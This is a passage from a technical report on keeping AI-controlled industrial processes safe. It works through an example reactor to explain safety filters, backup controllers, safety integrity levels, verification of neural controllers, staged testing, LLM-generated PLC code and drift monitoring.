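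The monitor has to act before the process reaches a limit, because an accident can become unavoidable while the process is still within its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that is acceptable now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can remain in acceptable states forever. The monitor has to keep the process in the safe set.

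In the simplest version, it repeats four steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model to predict the state of the process at the next check if that command goes ahead.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes to the valve.
4. If it is not, the backup controller takes over.

None of these steps depends on how the AI works. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup once and do not have to repeat the work when someone retrains the AI, which happened daily in the cooling system run by Luo and colleagues. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as its runtime layer partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

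### The last safe moment to switch

For the example reactor, the size of the safe set depends mainly on how long the backup needs to take over. Suppose it needs 20 seconds, because the system has to confirm the fault, start the backup and move the valve. In the worst case the AI adds no cooling during that time and the full disturbance is present, so a reactor that starts at x reaches

(x + 3)e^(20/60) − 3

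This must not exceed 10 °C, so x ≤ 13e^(−1/3) − 3, or 6.3 °C. The monitor has to start the switch by the time x reaches that limit.

When the backup takes over, the temperature may be almost at the trip limit, and the switch is useless if cooling can no longer bring it down. At 10 °C with full cooling and the full disturbance, the rate of change is

10/60 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.033 °C per second

The reactor therefore cools, slowly at first, and drops back below the alarm temperature after about 75 seconds. The PLC's ordinary control law, c = 0.05x, is good enough as a backup because it opens the valve fully at any temperature above 5 °C.

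With a backup that is already running and a faster valve, the takeover might take only 5 seconds. The same formula then gives a switching point of 8.96 °C. A slow takeover narrows the temperature range in which the AI can operate by nearly 3 °C. If the takeover needed more than 29 seconds, the switch would have to come before the alarm, and beyond 88 seconds even a reactor at its target temperature would be outside the safe set.

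CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to conventional control, but do not say how to choose them. For a process with a known model, a calculation like this one gives the threshold, but only if the readings and the model are accurate.

An old reading has the same effect as a slow takeover. If the monitor's temperature reading is 10 seconds old, the 20 seconds become 30 and the threshold falls to about 4.9 °C. A reading that is 4 °C too low is worse, because the monitor would switch at a true temperature of 10.3 °C, after the reactor should have tripped. Only the trip's separate sensor protects against that fault.

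The model can also be wrong. A more concentrated feed might make the reaction 20 per cent more sensitive to temperature, so that each degree adds 1/50 instead of 1/60 °C per second. A switch at 6.3 °C would then let the reactor reach 10.6 °C. Full cooling would only just balance the reaction and the disturbance at 10 °C, so the trip would already be at the point of no return. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for a range of models, but the threshold must then be lower, here 5.8 °C.

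### Switching back

After a switch to the backup controller, a person or the system must decide when the AI may resume control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the backup stays in control permanently. That is safe, but after one brief disturbance the plant could lose the benefit of its AI until an engineer intervenes.

The opposite policy is to return control as soon as the process is back in the safe set. The two controllers may then alternate every few seconds near the threshold. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and it can wear out valves and other actuators. A lower threshold for returning control reduces chatter but does not correct a faulty AI. If the reactor's AI never adds cooling and regains control each time the temperature falls to 2 °C, the full disturbance produces a cycle of a little over three minutes.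 With a 20-second takeover, the reactor would come within a fraction of a degree of the trip 19 times an hour. A sensible system would therefore also count the switches and leave the backup in control after the second or third until someone has found the cause.

Phan and colleagues propose a system that also corrects the AI. After the neural controller produces an unsafe command, the system retrains it and then gives it back control. They tested the system on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. In a plant, an AI that changes after each fault would be harder to investigate, though the monitor would limit the new version just as it limited the old one.

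### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch discards the AI's command completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function allows the correction. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, so that it measures the remaining margin. A command is acceptable if

h′ ≥ −γh

which means that the margin may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction γ per second. As the process nears the edge, it has to approach more and more slowly and never crosses. Out of all acceptable commands, the filter sends the one closest to the AI's proposal.

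For the example reactor, an engineer might set the edge at 8 °C, two degrees short of the trip, so that h = 8 − x, and let the margin shrink by at most 5 per cent per second. With the worst disturbance, the condition becomes

c ≥ x/60 + 0.05 − 0.05(8 − x)

The filter in effect sets a hard lower limit that rises with temperature. Below 5.25 °C the right-hand side is negative, so the filter does not restrict the AI. It requires at least 0.05 at 6 °C, 0.117 at 7 °C and 0.183 at 8 °C. If the AI proposes 0.02 at 7 °C, the filter sends 0.117 instead, but it passes a proposal of 0.15 unchanged.

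The valve must be able to deliver what the condition requires. The reactor's valve can add 0.25, which is enough everywhere up to 8 °C. A valve with a maximum of 0.15 could not satisfy the condition above 7.5 °C, so the filter would have no acceptable command to send in that range.

A larger γ lets the AI act freely for longer but makes the filter more abrupt. With γ = 0.5, the filter would not intervene until 7.6 °C, and the required cooling would rise so steeply that the formula for delay limits allows only 3 seconds between reading and effect. With γ = 0.05, the limit is 20 seconds. A plant whose valve takes six seconds to move could use only the gentler filter. This is an example of a more general problem. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) reports that a barrier filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within its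 limits, but changed how the controlled aircraft behaved while the filter was active, so the original controller's guaranteed tolerance for errors no longer applied.

The reactor has a single variable, so h is easy to write down. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls the search for a suitable function the main drawback of the method, because a real process may have dozens of interacting variables. Another technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, can compute the largest possible safe set, but it uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion.

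### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. It works like model predictive control, but its aim is to stay close to the AI's command. At each step, it searches for a plan that meets three conditions:

- The first command is as close as possible to the AI's proposal.
- The process stays within its limits at every step of the plan.
- The plan ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the process safe indefinitely.

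Only the first command reaches the plant, and the rest of the plan proves that the plant can return to the final region. For the reactor, this region can be all temperatures up to 5 °C, because c = 0.05x keeps it there even under the full disturbance.

Suppose each step lasts ten seconds, the limit is still 8 °C, and the AI proposes no cooling when the reactor is at 6 °C. In the worst case, the temperature reaches 7.6 °C after one step. Full cooling then lowers it to 6.8, 5.9 and 4.8 °C over the next three steps, so a safe plan exists and the filter accepts the proposal. At 7 °C, the same proposal could lead to 8.8 °C. The filter raises c to 0.075, which is just enough to stop at 8 °C, and full cooling brings the reactor below 5 °C four steps later. The gentle barrier filter would have required a c of 0.117 at 7 °C, so the predictive filter interferes less here.

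A predictive filter needs more computing while the plant runs than a barrier filter does. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a barrier filter has to satisfy a condition for only one step, while a predictive filter solves an optimisation problem over the whole plan. A computer can solve this problem quickly and reliably for linear models with simple limits, but the problem is much harder for nonlinear models, and the solver may not finish in time.

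If a solver is late, the plant can continue with the previous plan, which is still valid, so the delay need not be dangerous. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) extends this idea to a backup controller that may itself be wrong. The architecture checks each plan the backup proposes and follows the last good one if a new plan fails. This helps when a provably safe backup is hard to build, but the proof of safety then depends entirely on the checking program and its model.

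| Method | Condition it checks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The next state is one from which the backup can recover | A model of the process under the backup, including the time to take over |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin shrinks no faster than a set rate | A suitable function h and a model of the next moment |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe plan exists that begins near the AI's command | A model that is accurate for the length of the plan |

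### Evidence from practice

Much of the 2026 research on safety filters has not been tested in a working plant. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) describes a test on a simulated 60 Hz power grid, where filters at individual inverters had to keep the local frequency within 0.07 Hz of its normal value. Several frequencies fell too low without the filters, but all stayed within the band with them, both in the simplified model used for the design and in a much more detailed one. The result from the detailed model is more valuable because it tests whether the filter still works when the design model is imperfect. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a predictive filter that learns its parameters instead of using an explicit model. It did well on benchmark tasks, but its safety certificate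 does not yet cover uncertainty in the system, and the paper leaves use on real equipment to future work. Schoellig and colleagues list process control among the applications of learning-based control, but they describe no plant trial of a safety filter.

In the field trials of AI control, the cooling system of Luo and colleagues had the nearest equivalent. The system screened actions using the predictions of learned networks, so the screening offered no guarantee.

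The best record in real operation comes from aviation. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system called Auto GCAS, which predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls it level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it.

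Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot. Its requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. In one study, a pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make them do so. After tests with pilots, the designers made the system intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

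A plant has a similar reason to avoid false alarms. If nothing disturbed the reactor at 6.3 °C, it would reach only 8.8 °C during the 20-second takeover, so many switches to the backup would prove unnecessary, and each could spoil a batch. Managers who lose enough batches will want a higher threshold. But a plant should not copy the way Auto GCAS stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed. That is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying. If the primary controller is an unverified AI and the monitor loses its temperature signal, the backup or the trip should take over.

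### Safety integrity levels and layered risk

If the filter and the backup both fail, the safety instrumented system must act. Engineers call such a situation a demand. The standard IEC 61508 defines the four safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales, one for functions that face at most one demand a year and another for functions that face more demands or operate continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
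|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) describes a complete function, from sensor to valve, and depends on maintenance. If hidden faults disable 1 per cent of such functions each year and technicians test them annually, a function is out of order 0.5 per cent of the time on average, which is SIL 2. If they test the same equipment only every three years, the average rises to 1.5 per cent and the function drops to SIL 1.

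Suppose the example reactor has half a dangerous demand a year, all of them caused by the AI. The safety function fails 0.5 per cent of the time and the relief valve 1 per cent. If the failures are independent, the rate of accidents is

0.5 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

or one in 40,000 years. The filter and the backup contribute through the first number. If the AI alone would have caused five demands a year, they have to stop nine out of ten to bring the rate down to half a demand.

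The demand rate is also the least certain of these numbers. A valve maker can draw on the records of thousands of similar valves, but a newly trained controller has no such history. Even after a year without a demand, the true rate could still be as high as three a year (at 95 per cent confidence), which would make accidents six times as frequent as calculated.

### When the layers are not independent

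Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the event that causes a demand does not also disable the safety function. If the same event does both in 5 per cent of AI-caused demands, and the safety function fails by chance in 0.5 per cent of the rest, it fails in about 5.5 per cent of AI-caused demands in total.

| Case | Safety function fails | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
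| Independent layers | 0.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 40,000 years |
| 5% of demands also disable it | 5.5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 years |
| As above, with a SIL 3 function that fails 0.05% of the time | 5.0% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 years |

The accident rate rises about elevenfold, and a function that would count as SIL 2 on its own performs like SIL 1. A function ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for most of the accidents. To keep the increase below 10 per cent, no more than about 1 in 2,000 demands could also disable the safety function.

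Such links are easy to create by accident. Designers may connect the AI and the trip to the same temperature sensor to save money. An engineer may give the AI's account permission to change settings throughout the control system, including the trip limit. A technician may bypass the trip for a test and forget to restore it, leaving the AI running the plant without it.

The relief valve has no software to corrupt, but it is sized for the worst runaway that the designers expected. If an optimiser enriches the feed to make more product, the reaction may release gas faster than the valve can vent it. The valve would then no longer give adequate protection, even though the AI had not altered it. Any limits on what the AI may optimise therefore have to keep the process within the conditions assumed when the valve was sized.

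### Where a safety function may run

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false data. This fits the layered calculation, since nobody can assign a language model a believable probability of failure on demand. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, cite a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on the alternative, which is to put non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls.

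A conventional safety function does not need its own cables, because its messages can cross an ordinary network under the black channel principle. Engineers treat the network as a black box in which anything could happen to a message, and put all the protection into the certified devices at each end. The sender adds extra data to every message, and the receiver checks that data.

| What the network may do | How the receiver notices |
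|---|---|
| Alter a message | The checksum no longer matches |
| Lose, repeat or reorder messages | The running number is wrong |
| Deliver a message from another device | The sender's identity is wrong |
| Delay messages or stop delivering them | No valid message arrives before a time limit |

In each case the receiver brings the process to its safe state. The switches, radio links and servers in between need no safety certificate, because their failures are extremely unlikely to go unnoticed. A 32-bit checksum, for example, misses roughly one random corruption in four billion. But it does not protect against an intruder who knows the protocol and calculates a correct checksum for a false message.

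The time limit has to fit the process. Under the full disturbance and without extra cooling, the example reactor's temperature rises from the trip at 10 °C to 12 °C in about 8.5 seconds, and at 12 °C even full cooling may not bring it back down. If the feed has to stop within that time, and the sensor needs one second and the shut-off valve four, 3.5 seconds remain for the messages and the logic, so a time limit of two seconds would be safe.

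It would also turn every interruption of more than two seconds into a shutdown. If the trip logic ran in a remote data centre, the internet link with 500 gaps of 63 seconds a year would shut the reactor down 500 times. The black channel makes a bad network safe to use but no more available. In the prototype that Jin and colleagues built, the principle could make a robot stop instead of collide when a position report is late, but the robots would spend much of their time standing still if the network were poor. Frequent shutdowns also add risk, because each one leads to a restart. These are good reasons to keep safety logic on site even where a protocol would allow it to run elsewhere.

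### Fail-safe virtual PLCs

On site, safety logic no longer needs a dedicated safety controller. Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* describes the Siemens Simatic S7-1500VF, a virtual PLC for safety functions up to SIL 3. TÜV, a German testing organisation, has approved it under IEC 61508. It needs no special hardware on the host computer, and pilot customers were already using it. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Fail safe virtual controllers* calls it the first fail-safe virtual controller on the market. The same article describes Audi's use of the Siemens virtual PLC but does not establish that Audi runs safety functions on it.

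CODESYS, a German maker of control software, offers a similar product. In *Virtual safety controller according to IEC 61508 SIL3 without hardware binding*, the company promises SIL 3 through a method called diversified encoding. A traditional safety controller has two processors that check each other. CODESYS instead splits the program into two logical channels in software, using an approach based on an older technique called coded processing.

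In a simple form of coded processing, the second channel multiplies every number by a constant such as 97. The sum 3 + 4 becomes 291 + 388 = 679, which is 7 × 97. If a memory fault flips one bit of the result, the result is no longer a multiple of 97, and the program detects the error without knowing what caused it. This applies the black channel principle to a computer, since the method can use an untrustworthy processor as long as its errors are detectable.

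Such a certificate covers the ability to detect errors and stop safely, not the ability to keep running. If an AI program on the same server takes all the processor time, the virtual safety PLC misses its deadline and the shut-off valve closes, which keeps the reactor safe but ruins the batch. A separate server, or at least a reserved processor core, makes such losses less likely.

A virtual PLC can also run on site. Siemens' *virtuel plc*, a set of slides that predates the fail-safe version, describes the ordinary virtual PLC running on industrial computers inside the factory and exchanging data with its input and output modules every millisecond. A fog node in the room next to the reactor could therefore host the trip logic, provided that the sensor and shut-off valve remain separate from those the AI uses and that neither the AI nor the orchestrator can change the 10 °C limit.

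## Verifying and testing AI-driven control, before and after deployment

The risk calculation for the example reactor assumed that the AI causes one dangerous demand every two years on average. Engineers can support a figure like that by proving that the controller keeps the process within its limits, or by running the controller for a long time and counting the failures. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, while testing covers only the cases tried but can show that an assumption is wrong.

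### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a process could reach from a given set of starting states. When a neural network controls the process, the verifier first calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network could produce from the possible readings. It then uses a model of the plant to calculate every state those outputs could lead to before the network runs again. It repeats both steps until it reaches a chosen time. If none of the calculated states is unsafe, the process stays safe in the model for every possible run up to that time, including runs that no tester would have thought of.

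The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers use simpler sets that are slightly too large, and the excess can build up from step to step. A verifier therefore returns one of three verdicts: verified, falsified (it found a run that breaks the requirement) or unknown (the enlarged set touches the unsafe region, but perhaps no real run does).

A tiny network for the example reactor shows where the excess comes from. Its two neurons calculate max(0, 0.1x) and max(0, 0.05x), where x is the temperature in °C above target, and its output is the first result minus the second. For x from 0 to 5, the output is exactly 0.05x, so it ranges from 0 to 0.25. A simple verifier that treats the neurons separately gets 0 to 0.5 for the first and 0 to 0.25 for the second, which gives an output range of −0.25 to 0.5. This range is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for both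 neurons depending on the same x.

If the verification tool splits the temperature range into 25 pieces of 0.2 °C and repeats the calculation for each, it can prove that the output stays within 0.02 of 0.05x. Splitting takes little computation with one variable, but with 12 variables, cutting each range in half already produces 4,096 pieces. Better tools track how the neurons depend on each other and need fewer splits.

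### A proof for the example reactor

A trained network would only approximate the control law. Suppose a verifier proves that its output stays within 0.02 of 0.05x for every x from 0 to 5. The cooling is then at least 0.05x − 0.02, and under the worst disturbance

x′ ≤ x/60 − (0.05x − 0.02) + 0.05 = −x/30 + 0.07

The right-hand side is zero at x = 2.1 and negative above it. A temperature below 2.1 °C therefore never rises above that value, and one between 2.1 and 5 °C falls back towards it. The exact law holds the reactor at 1.5 °C, so the network's error can add up to 0.6 °C. This result holds indefinitely. It also holds whatever the network does below the target temperature, because the reactor would have to warm through the verified range to reach 2.1 °C.

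The proof assumes that the equation describes the plant, that the sensor is accurate, that the valve delivers what the network commands, and that no time passes between reading and effect. The table shows what happens to the 2.1 °C limit when one of these assumptions fails.

| What differs from the assumptions | Highest temperature above target |
|---|---|
| Each degree adds 1/50 instead of 1/60 °C per second | 2.3 °C |
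| The valve delivers 80 per cent of the command | 2.8 °C |
| The sensor reads 1 °C too low | 3.6 °C |
| The sensor reads 2 °C too low | 5.1 °C, above the alarm |
| Delay of up to about 8 seconds, starting at the target | 2.1 °C |
| Delay of more than about 26 seconds | No limit, because the loop can become unstable |

An engineer can account for such errors in the proof by stating them in advance. A reactor whose sensor may read 1 °C too low still has a proven limit of 3.6 °C, which is below the alarm threshold. In a cloud-fog system, the orchestrator can change the delay by moving the controller to another computer, so it has to treat the 8 seconds as a condition when choosing where the controller runs.

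### What verification tools can handle

An annual competition shows how far this approach extends beyond a single loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The tools' developers helped write the report, but every tool ran on the same hardware and the code is public. The problems involve vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and laboratory rigs such as pendulums, but no process plants.

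The networks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and they control at most six inputs of the plant model. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested in real buildings took in 50 measurements and returned 12 outputs. A language model has billions of parameters. For controllers this large, engineers have to rely on testing and on verified software around the AI, such as a safety filter.

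The largest plant model that a tool fully verified was that of a small drone, with 12 state variables. The drone's controller had three layers of 64 neurons and had to bring the drone to a set height and keep it there within a five-second period. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting conditions into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed the ranges of starting conditions by a factor of 100.

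Small problems can also be hard to verify. A spacecraft docking problem with four state variables has remained unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety limit, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance to the other craft. Balancing a pole on a cart also involves four variables, and the network acts every 0.02 seconds, with each step adding to the overestimate. CORA verified this problem only after its developers cut the starting ranges to 40 per cent. The verdicts in 2026 were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several problems.

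One pendulum problem shows why update timing matters in cloud-fog automation. Three tools verified the controller when they modeled it as updating its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a run that missed the requirement. An engineer who moved this controller to a faster server and shortened its cycle would invalidate the proof, even though the change looks like an improvement.

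The way a neural network is trained can make it easier to verify. One experiment compared two networks for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, one trained in the usual way on single states and the other on sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Operators should therefore decide whether they want a proof before they train the controller.

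### Tests from simulation to live operation

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test first on dedicated infrastructure, where rough simulations allow quick changes, and then on realistic equipment before any test in production. The table describes each stage.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The control software | Wrong signs or limits, a badly chosen reward | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
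| Automated search for failures | The control software | Rare combinations of disturbances, outages and starting states | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Digital twin | The software and recent data from the plant | Effects of this plant's wear, feed and settings | Conditions that the data do not contain |
| Hardware in the loop | PLC, fog node, network and orchestrator | Late messages, wrong clocks, failed takeovers | Errors in the simulated process |
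| Running without acting | Everything except the AI's effect on the plant | Missing readings, wrong units, unfamiliar conditions | Effects of the AI's own commands |
| Limited live operation | Everything, within narrow limits | How the plant responds to the AI | Rare events |

In an automated search, a program varies the conditions of a simulation and looks for the run that comes closest to an accident. Suppose a tester cuts the example reactor's cloud connection for 60 seconds while it rests at 1.5 °C under the full disturbance, with no backup. The temperature peaks at 9.2 °C and the reactor passes. A search that also varies the number and timing of outages would find that a second outage, 30 seconds after the first ends, trips the reactor within 13 seconds. The competition tools' developers use similar methods. In one problem, JuliaReach's developers started a simulated aircraft from the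 highest permitted value of each variable, and the aircraft left its safe region within seven control steps.

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to one plant by feeding it that plant's data. If scale has narrowed the reactor's cooling valve, an up-to-date twin can show how a new controller would perform with the narrower valve. But a twin can make the same errors as the AI it is used to test. If it is trained on the year of records in which cooling always rose with temperature, it may also predict that a hot reactor cools by itself. An optimiser that closes the valve would then pass the test. The twin needs some independent basis, such as physical equations or data from deliberate changes to the valve.

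Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller, network and servers to a simulated process. This is the safest place to provoke faults of the network and the orchestrator. While the simulated reactor is under the full disturbance, an engineer can:

- switch off the fog node that runs the controller;
- cut the link between two redundant controllers, to see whether both command the valve;
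- set one clock 20 seconds slow;
- load the server with other work;
- order the orchestrator to move the controller, or cut off the cloud and see whether local tasks still restart.

The reactor passes the test if it stays below 5 °C and the valve takes commands from only one controller throughout. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter. But tests of a virtual controller on a test server reveal little about its timing on the production server, and short tests miss occasional faults. One virtual PLC that Rácz and Reider measured stopped only a few times during an hour.

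Next, the AI can run alongside the existing controller. It receives live readings and calculates commands, but the software only records them. This reveals problems with real data, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong unit. It cannot reveal oscillation, because the AI's commands do not affect the next reading. For example, the steep law c = 0.5x would make the real valve open and close every 30 seconds, but the recordings would show only a steady command for more cooling. A good controller can also look bad at this stage. One that adds up past errors would command more and more cooling, because the 1.5 °C error it could have removed never goes away.

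Live operation can begin with limits that make the AI's mistakes harmless. The reactor's PLC could calculate 0.05x itself and let the AI change the result by at most 0.02. The 2.1 °C limit then follows from the same inequality as before, without any proof about the network. If the trial goes well, engineers can increase the AI's allowed change to 0.05 and later to 0.1, which raises the temperature limit to 3.0 °C and then 4.5 °C. Yokogawa's project at the JSR plant went through several of these stages before its 35-day trial.

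### AI-written PLC code

AI can also write a control program instead of running the process itself. Engineers can read and test the finished program like any other, and it doesn't change while the plant runs. Researchers usually ask a language model for Structured Text, a standard PLC language that resembles Pascal, and then process the result in a loop:

1. The language model generates a program from a written requirement.
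2. A compiler checks that the program can run.
3. A model checker tests whether it can ever violate a stated property.
4. The language model receives the errors and repairs the program.

A model checker explores every state that the program could reach with any sequence of inputs. For the reactor, a property to check might be that the extra cooling is never zero when the temperature is above 5 °C. If the program can violate this property, the model checker returns a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation, which gives the language model a specific fault to repair.

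Two systems from 2024 established this approach. LLM4PLC let a user guide the loop and raised the pass rate from 47 to 72 per cent, according to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Agents4PLC automated the work with several cooperating agents. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports that it had a success rate of 68 per cent on 16 easy tasks and 42.3 per cent on seven medium ones. *AutoPLC* (2024) reported that 78 per cent of its programs for those 23 tasks passed formal verification.

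*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later used a stricter test, comparing AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan (one cycle of a PLC). Across 301 tasks, eight language models and four ways of using them, 84 per cent of the programs compiled but only 72 per cent behaved correctly. Comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of 157 faulty programs, and comparing outputs at every fifth scan missed 34.

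In one example, GPT-4o wrote a program that should have shifted four stored bits by one place. The program copied the new value into the first place before moving the old one, so the new value spread through all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset hid the error. Valves controlled by those outputs would have received wrong commands during those scans.

Even a program with correct outputs may fail at its task in a plant. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated machines in 100 tasks. A typical mistake was to close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper was slow, though still within its specification, the lift rose without the workpiece. GPT-5.5 completed about 84 per cent each of the easy and medium cases but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the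 hard motion-control cases, 65 per cent of runs broke a safety rule. The simulated machines have not been checked against real ones, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting accidents.

Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that generate and verify code, including LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, all with GPT-5.5. None was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 directly. In one case, Agents4PLC wrote a program that satisfied every property it had generated but could not hand over a workpiece. Both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the release, but the machine could confirm it only afterward. The model checker worked correctly, but the program and the properties were based on the same misunderstanding. Somebody other than the program's author, human or AI, should therefore write the properties.

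The evidence for verification loops is mixed. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also runs each program and repairs what fails. The system passed an average of 72.6 per cent of 117 tasks across seven language models, compared with 63.9 per cent for the best competing system. A program passes if it satisfies 80 per cent of its properties, so a passing program can still violate a safety rule. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, an adapted version of SemaPLC did better than GPT-5.5 alone on some medium tasks and worse on the hard ones. The adaptation and the computing budget may explain part of the difference.

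The expected results used in testing can also be wrong. Engineers checked the 117 tasks taken from Agents4PLC and found defects in the expected results of 43. Tu and colleagues, most of whom work for Midea or the robot maker KUKA, also report that KUKA projects took 45 per cent less development time with the system. This figure comes from internal project reports and does not measure faults in the finished programs.

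### How much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At λ = 3/T this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, we can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/T.

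The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for functions in continuous use is one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that rate, a controller must run for three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years on one plant. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stricter target from an architect of driver-assistance systems, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would take 300 million failure-free hours to support.

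The AI does not have to reach such a rate alone, because the safety layers also reduce the risk. Six years without a dangerous demand are enough to support the rate of half a demand a year used in the reactor calculation. The trip and the relief valve provide the rest of the risk reduction, and they have their own test records.

Simulated hours cannot replace real operating hours. A computer can simulate three million hours of reactor operation in a short time, but the results cover only the faults that somebody put into the simulator.

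A company with many plants can accumulate operating hours faster. In principle, 342 identical reactors need only one year. Their hours can be combined if they run the same software version on equivalent equipment, work under similar conditions, fail independently and report every failure. Car makers can come close to this with thousands of cars of one model. Hours from chemical plants are harder to combine because the plants usually differ in feed, valves and history. If each plant also retrains the model on its own data, each site has a different controller.

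An average can also hide one bad plant. Suppose one of the 342 reactors has an unusual feed, and its AI fails once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate. That reactor still has a 42 per cent chance of running for the year without an AI failure. If the other reactors have none either, the combined record supports the claim that the AI meets the target, even though it is far from doing so at this plant.

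Independence is especially doubtful when the plants share a cloud service. A software error triggered by a particular date would affect all 342 on the same day. Before then, the fleet would have run for millions of hours without triggering it, so for faults like this, 342 plants provide hardly more evidence than one.

### Detecting drift

All this evidence applies to the plant as it was when the evidence was collected. If the plant or its data later move away from those the model was trained on, the model can become less accurate, which is called drift. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators log the AI's inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds and use statistical methods to watch for unusual values.

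For the reactor, a monitor could predict the temperature ten seconds ahead and compare the prediction with the reading. Suppose scale has narrowed the valve so that it delivers only 80 per cent of the command. At a command of 0.07, the reactor gets 0.014 °C per second less cooling and ends up 0.14 °C warmer than predicted. If each comparison has a random error of 0.5 °C, a single comparison is too noisy to show the change. Averaging 100 comparisons, which takes about 17 minutes, reduces the error to about 0.05 °C, small enough for the monitor to detect it.

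A slightly warmer feed would produce the same difference. It may be impossible to tell the two causes apart from ordinary records, because the controller adds cooling in both cases. A small, deliberate change to the valve position would distinguish them, because a narrowed valve responds too weakly.

A lasting change of feed may justify retraining the model, but a narrowed valve needs cleaning. If the plant retrains its model automatically on recent data, the new model fits the behaviour of the narrowed valve and the warning disappears, even though the maximum cooling has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20. The reactor then has less protection in an emergency than its engineers believe.

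### Updates, staged release and rollback

Jin and colleagues expect central upgrades to be one advantage of cloud-fog automation, but such upgrades also allow one faulty version to reach every plant within minutes. An update should therefore wait at the plant until staff there, or rules they have set, allow it to start. The reactor could be updated between batches, while the PLC controls it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to secure contracts that let them decide when AI features are switched on or off.

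In a staged release, the new version runs first at one plant, then at a few and finally at all of them. The length of each stage depends on the faults it should catch. If a fault appears on average once in 100 plant-days, a week at one plant has only a 7 per cent chance of revealing it, while two weeks at 20 plants has a 94 per cent chance. The first group should include unusual plants, because good results at 20 easy plants are weak evidence that the new version will work at a difficult one.

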